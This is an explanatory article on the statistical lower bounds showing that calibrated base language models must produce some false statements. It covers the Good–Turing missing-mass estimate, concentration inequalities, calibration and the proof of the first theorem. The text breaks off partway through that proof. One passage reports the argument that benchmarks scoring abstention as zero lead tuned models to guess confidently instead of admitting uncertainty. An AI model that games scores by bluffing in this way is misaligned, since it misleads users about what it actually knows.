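# Why Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate: The Statistical Lower Bounds

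## What do these theorems say, and about which models?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a huge collection of text to produce more text. Its output is mostly fluent and sometimes false, and a plausible falsehood of this kind is usually called a hallucination. In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best freely available models, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the computer scientist who led the work. They told it to give a date only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

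Since 2024, a few related theorems have established a lower bound on how often a language model produces falsehoods if its probabilities match the statistics of its training text. Some hallucination would remain in such a model even without the defects that most explanations blame, such as false or outdated statements in the training text or a weakness in the network's design.

Birthdays are the standard example. Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, always correctly, and 20 million of those statements (20%) are the only mention of that person's birthday. A model that has learned to match this text, and has had no other training, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when people come up as often as they do in the text. These unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text, and the share of birthdays stated only once is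 a good estimate of how much is missing. The model may still perfectly reproduce the 20 million birthdays that appear once.

### A language model as a probability distribution

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Every possible string of tokens (words or pieces of words) has a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The model generates a text by drawing a string at random according to these probabilities.

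Actual chatbots produce one token at a time, which looks like a different activity. Mathematically it is the same one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it:

D(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

If a model starts a text with "Tuna" one time in a thousand, follows it with "is" one time in ten, and follows "Tuna is" with "divine" one time in fifty, it produces a text beginning "Tuna is divine" two times in a million. Conversely, the probability of a next word is the total probability of all texts that start with the given words and continue with that one, divided by the total probability of all texts that start with the given words. Any next-word predictor therefore defines a distribution over documents, and vice versa.

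A model that composed whole documents at once, with the same probabilities, would produce the same false birthdays equally often. This rules out, at least statistically, the popular explanation that a model hallucinates because, having written "Adam Kalai was born on", it has to continue with some date, known or not. Kalai and Vempala do allow that working word by word could matter for computational reasons, since a network can do only so much calculation per word. They compare it to a book, which can be printed in order in a single pass although nobody writes one that way.

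The equivalence highlights that people judge the same distribution by two standards: how well it predicts text and whether the statements it generates are true. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, because people do write such sentences. But a program that makes up sentences about who ate what, and where, will almost always produce false ones. The theorems show that, for some kinds of fact, a model that predicts text well must often generate false statements.

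### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, fits the model's distribution to a large body of text and produces a base model. Cross-entropy measures the fit. It is the average of −log q(x) over texts x drawn from the training distribution p, where q(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x. Using natural logarithms, −log q(x) is 0.7 for a text with probability one half, 6.9 for a text with probability one in a thousand, and infinite for a text with probability zero. The average is lowest when q equals p. The formula does not include whether a text is true, so assigning probability to a falsehood raises the cross-entropy only because it leaves less probability for the texts that do occur.

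When a text is about to give the birthday of a person the model has no information about, the model minimises its average loss under this objective by giving each date a probability of 1/365, leaving aside leap years and seasonal patterns in births. Its loss is then log 365, or 5.9. A model that put 90% on a single date and spread the rest evenly would have a lower loss one time in 365 and a much higher loss the other times, for an average of about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread, which also correctly describes how likely each date is to come next. But when the same model generates a birthday by sampling from that spread, the date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

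That calculation gives much of the intuition behind the theorems. The proofs must also establish how often a model is in this position, and that no training method avoids the errors while keeping the probabilities accurate. Kalai and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when the training text includes an occasional "I don't know", because a model that matches its text declines to answer only about as often as the text does.

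Post-training covers all the later steps that turn the base model into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they prefer, and it no longer aims only to match a distribution of text. The theorems don't rule out post-training that eliminates hallucination, but the model's probabilities would then no longer match the training text. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper therefore overstates the result. They write that it should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post for general readers about the 2025 paper, also lists inevitability as a common misconception, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

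The lower bounds apply to base models, while the chatbots people use have all been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that the errors persist in finished products because the usual benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores ends up with one that guesses. The lower bounds for base models don't depend on this argument about incentives.

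### What counts as a hallucination

The proofs divide a set of plausible texts into true texts and false texts. A model's hallucination rate is the total probability it gives to the false ones. In an example from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), "Timothée Chalamet starred in Dune: Part Two directed by Denis Villeneuve" is a fact, and the same sentence with Christopher Nolan as director is a hallucination. A longer text, such as a biography, counts as an error if it contains at least one falsehood.

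The definition covers only plausible texts, which excludes most of what the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s produced. Those models predicted each word from the two before it, and their output was mostly gibberish, which doesn't mislead anyone. The definition also depends only on a model's output, not on what the model "knows".

Kalai and Vempala (2024) define a fact, somewhat oddly, as any statement that the source of the training text has some chance of producing, and a hallucination as any other plausible statement. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a hallucination is then a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. A true sentence about an obscure person would count as false if Wikipedia left it out. Kalai and Vempala use this definition for simplicity and report that they could drop it without changing the results,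 though they would need more notation.

The theorems also make the simplifying assumptions that each document contains at most one fact, that documents are independent draws from one source, and that facts don't change over time. These simplifications matter less for a lower bound, because the aim is to find errors that remain under the best conditions. Both papers predict that messier data would lead to more errors, which is reasonable, but neither proves it in general.

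### Calibration

The theorems apply in full strength only to calibrated models. The statistician A. P. Dawid explained calibration in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for the other percentages. This is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average every day meets it without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

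Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to generated statements. If a model is calibrated, all the statements it produces with the same probability, say one in a billion each, also have an average frequency of one in a billion in the source. Miao and Kearns at one point describe calibration more loosely, as a match between the model's probability for a statement and the share of such statements that are factual, but the formula they then use compares how often the model and the source produce statements.

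In the birthday example, the model gives equal probability to each of the 365 possible statements about a stranger's birthday. In the source, one statement has all the probability and the other 364 have none. If the model mentions this stranger as often as the source does, its average probability over these statements matches the source's. The model is then perfectly calibrated on the group, although nearly every statement it generates from the group is false. Calibration in this sense doesn't prevent a model from generating falsehoods, and with facts like these it requires the model to generate some.

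Pretraining tends to produce calibration because systematic errors in probabilities are easy to correct. If it rains on half of the days for which a forecaster announced 30%, changing all those forecasts to 50% lowers the average loss. A similarly simple adjustment would lower the loss of a base model with such errors, and training usually makes that adjustment.

### Arbitrary and systematic facts

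The birthday argument depends on the facts being arbitrary, which Kalai and Vempala define as impossible to infer from other facts. A stranger's birthday is an example. A systematic fact follows from a rule that a model can learn. For example, a model that has learned how numbers are ordered can correctly state that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen that pair. There is no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts. When it does, there is another cause, perhaps that the network represents the rule badly.

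The floor is high for facts that follow no pattern and are also rarely mentioned in the training text. No rule predicts countries' capitals, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get them wrong, because every capital appears there many times. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies separately to each type of fact, so a base model has no single hallucination rate for theory to predict. The same model can have a high floor for people's lunches and a negligible one for capitals.

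Many facts fall between the two kinds. For example, someone who eats at the same place every day has a fairly predictable lunch, and Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as such people become more common.

### Why it takes a proof

A useful theorem about hallucination has to give a rate. It is easy to show that language models will hallucinate eventually, because they commonly give every string some positive probability, including false ones, but this wouldn't matter in practice if the probability of a hallucination were one in a trillion.

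A careless statement about rates, however, is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala gives a rough version of the result and then objects that it "can't be true", because a model could answer "I don't know" to everything and never state a falsehood. A model would also avoid falsehoods if it recited its error-free training text word for word, or if it matched the true distribution exactly, though learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. The theorems must therefore specify which models err, and they do so through a term for miscalibration. The further a model's probabilities are from matching the source, the lower the floor on its errors.

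### The sequence of results

The oldest ingredient is a method for estimating from one-off observations how much a sample has missed, devised by Alan Turing and published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953. Kalai and Vempala applied it in 2024 to language models generating text without a prompt. In September 2025 they, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, derived a similar bound from a more general result linking errors in generating text to errors in judging it, and extended it to prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The first experimental test, by Miao and Kearns, appeared in final form in February 2026. In May, Das and Srivastava showed that a model's tendency to produce statements absent from its training data leads to hallucination whether or not the model is calibrated. In November, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues addressed the case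 in which some unseen statements are likelier than others, in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), and argued that the one-off facts behind hallucination also allow for discoveries. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began a parallel line of work in 2024, which doesn't use probabilities, on whether a program that sees only valid examples can learn to produce new valid ones.

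## How can a sample reveal how much was never seen?

A training text alone is enough to estimate how often the facts it leaves out will come up, even though reading it can't reveal what those facts are. The quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the probability that the next draw from a source is absent from the sample. If the source produces item x with probability p(x), the missing mass M is the sum of p(x) over every x that the sample lacks. Because M adds up probabilities rather than counting items, one unseen celebrity who is mentioned often can add more to it than a thousand unseen people who are rarely mentioned.

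Suppose the sample is ten posts, each stating one person's birthday. Ana has three posts, Ben and Chloe have two each, and Dev, Ella and Femi have one each. Raw frequencies give a zero chance that the eleventh post is about somebody else, since these six people account for all ten posts. The Good–Turing estimator instead divides the number of items that occur exactly once by the size of the sample. Three people have a single post, so the estimated chance of a new person is 3/10.

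The estimator divides the number of singletons by the number of posts. Dividing by the number of people instead would give one half, since three of the six people are singletons. In larger samples, the two shares can be very far apart.

### From Enigma keys to animal species

Turing needed such an estimate during the Second World War, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000). Part of the key for the German navy's Enigma machine was a three-letter sequence, which the operator picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. Operators were likely to reuse certain entries, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to estimate the probability that the current, unknown sequence was on a list of those already used. The missing mass is one minus that probability.

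Good had worked with Turing and published the method with his permission. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagines a random sample of N animals from a population of many species and writes nᵣ for the number of species that occur r times in it. The natural estimate of such a species' frequency, r/N, is poor when r is small. Good replaces r with an adjusted count:

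r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

For an unseen species, r is 0, so the formula gives it an estimated frequency of n₁/(n₀N). Multiplying this by n₀, the unknown number of unseen species, cancels n₀ and gives them a combined frequency of n₁/N.

In the birthday example, the same formula reduces the combined share of the six people from 1 to 0.7. The formula is much less reliable for individual people in a sample this small. Nobody has four posts, so Ana, the most mentioned person, gets an estimated frequency of zero. Good therefore advises smoothing the numbers nᵣ before using the formula, though smoothing usually changes the estimate of the missing mass very little.

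### Why one-off items measure what is missing

We can remove one of the ten posts, treat the other nine as the sample, and use the removed post in place of the next draw. The removed post is about a new person exactly when none of the other nine is about that person, as with Dev's post but not Ana's. Scoring it 1 if the person is new and 0 otherwise gives a crude estimate of the missing mass of a nine-post sample. Averaging the scores over all ten posts gives 3/10.

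*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses this leave-one-out argument to extend the estimator to data with a distance between items, where an item counts as new if no other item lies near it. This might suit facts, since people word the same fact in many ways.

Leaving one out also introduces a small bias, because the estimate is really for a sample of N − 1 draws, and an extra draw can only lower the missing mass. The exact size of the bias follows from two expectations. Consider an item with probability p. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and in that case it adds p to the missing mass. Summing over all items gives

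E[M] = Σ p(1 − p)^N

The item occurs exactly once with probability N × p(1 − p)^(N−1), because there are N places where it could occur and the other N − 1 draws must miss it. Summing this over items gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by N gives

E[GT] = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

The difference between the two is

E[GT] − E[M] = Σ p²(1 − p)^(N−1) = (1/N) × Σ p × Pr[the item occurs exactly once]

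The last sum is the expected total probability of the singletons, which lies between 0 and 1. The estimator is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/N. For example, if there are ten posts and ten people are equally likely to come up in each, the expected missing mass is 0.35 and the expected estimate is 0.39.

This derivation assumes only that the draws are independent, so it holds for a distribution of any shape. An overestimate could make a lower bound on hallucination too high, but with 100 million birthday statements the overestimate is at most one in 100 million.

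### How far off a single sample can be

Expectations average over all the samples the source might have produced, but a developer has only one. A usable guarantee therefore has to show that both M and GT are probably close to their expectations.

It is easy to bound how far GT strays from its expectation. Replacing one draw changes the number of singletons by at most two, so it changes GT by at most 2/N. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that GT exceeds its expectation by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) with probability at most δ. The same bound holds for the probability that GT falls short by more than that amount.

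The missing mass, M, is harder because replacing a single draw can change it a lot. If an item with probability 0.3 occurs once in the sample and is replaced by a different item, M rises by 0.3. McAllester and Schapire showed that a large sample almost certainly contains every item that common, so only rare items contribute to M. Their general bound on the error shrinks as (ln N)/√N. They also proved a tighter bound, without the logarithm of N, on how far M can lie above the estimate, but left open whether a similar bound holds for how far M can lie below it. A lower bound on hallucination depends on that open case, because it has to limit how far M can fall below the singleton rate.

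*Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* (McAllester and Ortiz, 2003) removed the logarithm in both directions. The events "item x is missing" depend on each other, because draws that miss one item must land on others. This dependence makes extreme totals less likely, so a proof can treat the events as independent. The standard inequalities for independent sums still fail because the terms differ too much. A common item is very unlikely to be missing but adds a large amount if it is, while a rare item is almost always missing and adds a tiny amount.

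Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, found a simpler proof and improved the constant in the second of these bounds from 1.36 to 1.92:

Pr[M > E[M] + ε] ≤ e^(−Nε²)

Pr[M < E[M] − ε] ≤ e^(−1.92Nε²)

Khanloo and Haffari (2015), in *Novel Bernstein-like Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass*, have since improved on these results, but the work on hallucination uses the older ones. Kalai and Vempala combine them into a single statement. For any distribution, with probability at least 1 − γ,

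|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

The term 1/N accounts for the gap between the two expectations. The constant 2.42 is 1 + √2 rounded up, where the 1 allows for the variation in M and the √2 for the variation in GT. Kalai and colleagues adapt the same bound to a singleton rate that ignores "I don't know" answers.

At 99% confidence (γ = 0.01), the margin for the ten posts is 1.97. The missing mass and its estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so a margin this wide guarantees nothing about the estimate of 0.3. The margin is 0.059 for 10,000 statements and 0.0006 for 100 million. With 100 million statements in the earlier example, where 20% of the birthday statements are one-offs, the missing mass therefore lies between 19.94% and 20.06%. McAllester and Schapire's general bound would have left a margin of 1.7 percentage points.

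The typical error is several times smaller than these margins. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/N and 0.617/N, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.78/√N, or 0.008 for 10,000 statements. It also shows that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/N, so a better estimator could reduce this typical error by little more than a third.

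These guarantees concern the absolute difference between M and GT, so when the missing mass is tiny, the singleton rate can still be wrong by a large factor. For example, if each item in a source is half as probable as the one before, only one or two items on average occur exactly once, however large the sample. In roughly one sample in five, no item does, and the estimate is zero even though the sample always misses some items.

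*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports an earlier result that the ratio of the estimated missing mass to the true value need not approach one as the sample grows, but that it does when the probabilities of rare items fall off as a power law. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator makes this ratio approach one for every distribution. This limitation matters little for the hallucination theorems, because a lower bound of one in a million is of no practical interest even if the true figure is three in a million.

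### What makes the singleton rate high or low

The singleton rate depends on how mentions are distributed among people. If K people are equally likely to come up, the expected rate after N statements is (1 − 1/K)^(N−1), or about e^(−N/K). It falls very quickly once the text mentions each person several times on average. With a million people, it is 37% after a million statements and 0.7% after five million.

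Mentions of people, words and places are usually much less even. They often follow something like a power law, in which the item of rank j has a probability proportional to 1/j^a for some constant a. A few items then make up much of the text, followed by a long tail of rare ones. The table gives the expected singleton rate for the even case and for two power laws over infinitely many people.

| How often the source mentions each person | 10,000 statements | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
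|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million people, all equally often | 99% | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Rank j in proportion to 1/j^(10/9) | 45% | 28% | 18% | 11% |
| Rank j in proportion to 1/j² | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.0007% |

In the middle row, increasing the text ten-thousandfold, from a million statements to ten billion, lowers the singleton rate only from 28% to 11%. Each extra batch of text repeats some of the one-offs, so they no longer count as singletons, but it also brings in new people from further down the list. The last row also follows a power law, yet its singleton rate is negligible throughout, so a power law implies a high floor only if its tail is heavy enough.

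Kalai and Vempala remark that under power laws a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, even as datasets grow. This is correct for entities. As the text grows, the share of people who are mentioned only once approaches 90% in the middle row and 50% in the last. But their bound uses single mentions as a share of all statements, and that share falls in both rows.

Shakespeare's vocabulary shows how different the two shares can be. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in his works, of which 14,376, or 46%, occur only once. The Good-Turing singleton rate divides those 14,376 by the total length of the works, about 885,000 words, which gives 1.6%.

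The share of statements never seen can also stay constant if the source changes as the sample grows. In *Strong consistency of the Good-Turing estimator* (2006), Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni let the distribution change with the length of the text, so that no symbol ever becomes frequent. They showed that, under a mild condition, the missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate converge to the same fixed limit. For example, if each additional million birthday statements comes with a million additional people, all equally likely to come up, N/K stays at 1 and the rate stays at 37%. Training corpora may well grow somewhat like this, since a developer who has already collected the well-known websites has to turn to more obscure ones, but this is a conjecture and not part of the theorem.

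The number of one-offs also depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala expect them among unremarkable details, such as those in the minutes of a public meeting, but expect few among references to published articles, because authors advertise their work. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes.

### Removing duplicates

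Before pretraining, developers work hard to remove duplicate documents from the corpus. Kalai and Vempala mention this when they ask whether any fact would appear only once in a corpus that might cover the entire web. They don't measure the effect on the singleton rate, but removing duplicates clearly raises it. If Ben's two posts are copies of each other and a developer deletes one, four of the remaining nine posts are one-offs, and the rate rises from 0.30 to 0.44.

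The model hasn't lost any information, since Ben's birthday is still in the text. Whether 0.44 is the better estimate depends on where the copy came from. The estimator assumes independent draws, and a post copied automatically by a second website isn't an independent draw. If somebody duplicated the whole corpus, there would be no singletons left and the estimate would be zero, although the text would contain no new information about anybody. Deliberately repeating training examples lowers the rate in the same artificial way. Removing such copies brings the sample closer to the independent draws that the estimator assumes.

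Deleting too much causes the opposite error. A developer who kept only one statement per person, even where several people had independently written about Ana, would have six posts and six singletons. The estimate would be 1 regardless of the true missing mass. In practice, deduplication mostly removes closely matching texts, so two newspapers' separately written profiles of the same person both remain.

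Deduplication also changes the distribution the model learns to match, because removing copies of popular pages leaves obscure people with a larger share of the text. A singleton rate from the cleaned corpus is therefore an estimate for a source that resembles that corpus, not for the original web.

### What the estimate leaves out

The singleton rate gives only the total probability of everything unseen. It doesn't identify the missing people, show how the probability divides among them, or give their number, since a missing mass of 0.3 could belong to one person or to a billion. Good mostly didn't try to estimate the number of unseen species. Efron and Thisted derived a lower bound of about 35,000 for the number of words Shakespeare knew but never used. They also showed that no upper bound is possible, because any number of extremely rare words could be absent without affecting the counts.

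The estimate also holds only for further draws from the same source. If a chatbot's users ask mainly about their neighbours, but its training text is mainly about celebrities, the share of questions about unseen people will be much higher than the singleton rate.

The calculation doesn't use information about whether statements are true. The source in the theorems never produces a falsehood, so the missing mass consists entirely of unseen truths. But the counts don't show which of a stranger's 365 possible birthdays is the true one, and they don't determine how much probability a model gives to statements about this stranger.

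## How does the first theorem turn unseen facts into false statements?

The missing mass consists of true statements, and Kalai and Vempala use calibration to link it to false ones. A calibrated model must assign unseen statements about as much total probability as the source does. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and nothing in the training text shows which few are true. The model therefore puts nearly all of that probability on false statements, so its hallucination rate is at least close to the missing mass.

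Each step of this argument relies on an assumption, and the strength of the final bound depends on how well those assumptions fit a given kind of fact.

### A world drawn at random

The theorem starts from a large but finite set Y of plausible statements of some arbitrary kind, such as who ate what, where and on which day. Whoever applies the theorem chooses Y. It doesn't have to include everything that might be true, and it should exclude borderline cases and statements that follow from a rule. For citations, Kalai and Vempala suggest leaving out variants that differ only in details such as an author's middle name, because it's unclear whether they are false.

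The source is a probability distribution over documents. Each document contains at most one statement from Y, though many differently worded documents can contain the same statement. A document with no such statement counts as stating the "empty fact", which is always true. If we record only what each document states, the source becomes a distribution p over Y, and the trained language model becomes a distribution g over Y. The training text consists of N independent documents from the source. The model generates text without a prompt, which Kalai and Vempala note is equivalent to generating it after a fixed opening such as "Document:".

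The proof uses four subsets of Y:

- F, the facts, which the source has some chance of stating
- H, the hallucinations, which are all the other statements
- O, the statements observed in the training text
- U, the unobserved statements

Since the source produces only true statements, every observed statement is a fact, and every falsehood is in U. The rest of U consists of the facts missing from the training text. The missing mass M is p(U), and the hallucination rate is g(H).

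The limit of one fact per document mainly keeps the notation simple. But Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts might make hallucination rarer, in which case their bound wouldn't apply.

The theorem has to hold for every training algorithm. It couldn't do so in a single fixed world, because one possible algorithm ignores its training text and always outputs that world's true distribution, so it never hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala therefore treat the world as random. They draw a source at random from a distribution over possible sources, the source produces the training text, and the algorithm receives only that text. An algorithm with one world's truths built in would then do badly in nearly all the others. If the theorem holds with 99% probability, that probability is over both the choice of world and the choice of training text.

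Although there is only one actual world, the random world represents what remains uncertain after somebody has read the whole corpus. As Das and Srivastava point out, many different sources could have produced the same corpus, so the corpus alone doesn't determine how much a model trained on it hallucinates.

### Sparsity and regularity

Sparsity is the assumption that falsehoods far outnumber facts. Formally, there is a number s such that in every possible world

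|F| ≤ e^(−s) × |H|

where the bars denote the number of statements in a set. If there is one fact for every million falsehoods, s is 13.8.

Regularity is the assumption that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. It has two parts, which must hold for every possible training text:

Regular facts: Pr[y is in F | training text] is the same for every y in U

Regular probabilities: E[p(y) | training text] is the same for every y in U

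The first part concerns whether a statement is true, and the second concerns how often the source is likely to state it. A source that covers one town much more than another could satisfy the first part and violate the second. An unseen statement about the well-covered town would be no more likely to be true than one about the other town, but if it were true, it would be more likely to come up.

Regularity allows the source to mention some facts far more often than others. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, the facts are a random subset of Y, arranged in random order, and their frequencies fall off along that order as a power law. A few facts then come up very often and most hardly ever, but both conditions still hold because a statement's content gives no clue to whether it is true or how often it comes up.

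Few real subjects are this tidy, so there is also a relaxed version with a parameter r ≥ 1. Under r-regular facts, no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one:

Pr[y is in F | training text] ≤ r × E[|F ∩ U| | training text] / |U|

Here F ∩ U is the set of unseen facts. The condition for r-regular probabilities has the same form, with p(y) in place of the truth of y and p(U) in place of the number of unseen facts.

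Another of their examples, about lunches, needs this relaxed version. On each date, each person eats one randomly chosen dish at one randomly chosen restaurant, and the source reports all the lunches equally often. Suppose there are 144 million lunches, 1,000 dishes and 1,000 restaurants. Each lunch has a million possible descriptions, exactly one of which is true. A training text of 100 million statements covers about half of the lunches, so the missing mass and the singleton rate are both about 0.5.

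In this world, learning what Ana ate on Tuesday rules out the 999,999 other descriptions of that lunch. Each description of a lunch that the text doesn't mention still has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. That is twice the average over all unseen statements, because about half of those are already ruled out, so r is 2. Kalai and Vempala give a very loose limit on r for this example, the number of people times the number of dates. The actual value is about one divided by the share of lunches the text doesn't cover, so it stays small unless the text covers nearly everything. If people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes large and the bound weakens.

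### Calibration over meanings

To define calibration formally, Kalai and Vempala sort Y into bins of statements that the model generates with the same probability. They then form a coarsened version of p, written p̄ here, which spreads the source's probability evenly within each bin:

p̄(y) = p(B) / |B| for every statement y in bin B

A model is calibrated if g equals p̄. Its miscalibration is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

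Mis(g, p) = ½ × Σ |p̄(y) − g(y)|

The sum runs over all statements in Y. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that g and p̄ give to any single set of statements.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4% to each of 100 statements and 0.01% to each of 6,000 others. It draws 40% of its output from the first group and 60% from the second. If the source draws half of its statements from each group, the miscalibration is 0.1. How the source divides its probability within a group doesn't affect this figure. One true statement could have the second group's entire 50%, and the other 5,999 could all be false.

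Calibration alone therefore permits a wide range of hallucination rates. A model that picks uniformly from Y is perfectly calibrated, because everything in Y falls in one bin, yet in the world of lunches it would state a falsehood 999,999 times in a million. An exact copy of p is also perfectly calibrated and never states a falsehood. A model that only repeats its training text also never states a falsehood, but it is badly miscalibrated. It gives U no probability, while the source gives U probability M, so its miscalibration is at least M.

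Real models rarely give two statements exactly the same probability. If every bin contained a single statement, p̄ would equal p, and only an exact copy of the source would count as calibrated. The theorem therefore uses b bins of neighbouring probabilities, each with roughly 1/b of the model's output. Very wide bins are also a problem. Since p̄ is constant within each bin, any variation of g inside a bin counts as miscalibration. With one bin, the miscalibration is the distance between g and the uniform distribution.

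Kalai and Vempala also prove the bound for bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, where probabilities within a bin might differ by at most 10%. The proof works for any binning based on g alone.

Earlier work usually measured calibration over tokens, by comparing a model's next-word probabilities with the words that follow. Kalai and Vempala reject this measure because calibration over tokens doesn't force a model to hallucinate. Old trigram models took their next-word probabilities straight from counts in the training text, so they were calibrated over tokens, yet they produced mostly gibberish rather than hallucinations.

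A trigram model is far from calibrated when calibration is measured over meanings. Gibberish contains no facts, so the model produces the empty fact much more often than the source does. If 95% of its output is gibberish and half of the source's documents contain a fact, its miscalibration is at least 0.45 when the empty fact has its own bin. The theorem's lower bound on hallucination is then small or zero. Kalai and Vempala use this to explain why modern models hallucinate more than trigram models did, despite similar training data and objectives.

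Measuring calibration over meanings also deals with paraphrase. A model may split its probability for one birthday among hundreds of wordings, and their total determines how often it states that birthday. For many models, however, adding up all the wordings is infeasible. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect tests to be easier on synthetic data in which each fact has one standard wording. Still, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of their answers.

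### The bound

Corollary 1 is the simplest form of the result. It assumes sparsity and both kinds of regularity with r = 1. For any training algorithm and any number of bins fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ GT − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

GT is the singleton rate, as before. The term with s allows for some unseen statements the model generates being true, and for a side effect of the binning. The last term allows for the missing mass being lower than the singleton rate.

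Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's meals might state something that appears nowhere else, though they don't measure this. Take that singleton rate of 0.5, one fact per million falsehoods, 100 million documents and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). The sparsity term is 3 × 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0003. The sampling term is √(6 × 6.40/100,000,000) = 0.0006. Together they come to about 0.001, so

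g(H) ≥ 0.499 − Mis(g, p)

A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49.9% of its output, and a model with a miscalibration of 0.1 in at least 39.9%.

An exact copy of the source would violate this inequality, since its miscalibration and hallucination rate are both zero. The theorem allows such a model to exist, but the probability that an algorithm produces any model that violates the inequality is at most δ. To produce an exact copy, the algorithm would have to give the right probabilities to truths that its training text doesn't contain.

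The sampling term is negligible for realistic amounts of data, as Miao and Kearns say. They describe the sparsity term the same way, but it doesn't depend on the amount of data. It is small for lunches because each lunch has many possible descriptions. A birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the sparsity term is 3/(364 × 0.01), or 0.82, at 99% confidence. This is larger than a singleton rate of 0.2 or even 0.5, so the bound is uninformative. At 90% confidence the term falls to 0.08, and the bound becomes informative again.

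Birthdays, the standard example of an arbitrary fact, fit the first theorem rather badly because its proof multiplies a small average error by 3/δ to obtain a guarantee. A model that guesses birthdays for thousands of strangers will still be right only about once in 365 tries. The corresponding bound in Kalai and colleagues (2025) subtracts the ratio of valid statements to errors without multiplying it by 3/δ, so for birthdays it subtracts only about 0.003.

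### The proof

In the theorem, the world is drawn at random first and the training text second. For the proof, Kalai and Vempala reverse the order, drawing the training text first and then a world that could have produced it, weighted by its conditional probability given the text. Every combination of world and text has the same probability as before. Because the algorithm uses only the text, the model g is fixed before the truth of the unseen statements is decided. No amount of computing power or ingenuity can reveal the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network or the training method.

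The hallucination rate is the probability that the model gives to unseen statements, minus the part of it that falls on unseen truths:

g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U)

The proof has to show that g(U) is large and g(F ∩ U) is small.

A perfectly calibrated model gives U a probability of p̄(U), the coarsened version of the missing mass. Miscalibration is the largest difference between g and p̄ on any set, so for other models

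g(U) ≥ p̄(U) − Mis(g, p)

If every bin contained only seen or only unseen statements, p̄(U) would equal M. But a bin can contain both, and coarsening then moves probability between them. Suppose a bin contains 99 seen statements with probabilities near zero and one unseen truth with a probability of 0.3. Coarsening spreads the 0.3 evenly over all 100 statements, so a calibrated model could give the unseen truth a probability of only 0.003.

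Such a loss is unlikely, because the bins depend only on the model, and the model depends only on the training text. To put that particular statement in a bin with seen ones, the algorithm would have to single out an unseen statement that happens to be both true and frequent. Kalai and Vempala's Lemma 2 makes this precise. In each bin, the loss is at most the number of seen statements multiplied by the average source probability of the unseen ones. Taking the expectation over possible worlds and summing over the bins gives

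E[(M − p̄(U))₊] ≤ |O| × max E[p(y)]

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and the maximum is over unseen statements. With regular probabilities, each unseen statement has an expected probability of at most 1/|U|. The expected loss is therefore at most |O|/|U|. Every observed statement is a fact and every falsehood is unobserved, so this ratio is at most |F|/|H|, which sparsity limits to e^(−s).

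It remains to limit the probability that the model gives to unseen truths. Since g is fixed, its expected value is a weighted sum:

E[g(F ∩ U)] = Σ g(y) × Pr[y is in F] ≤ max Pr[y is in F]

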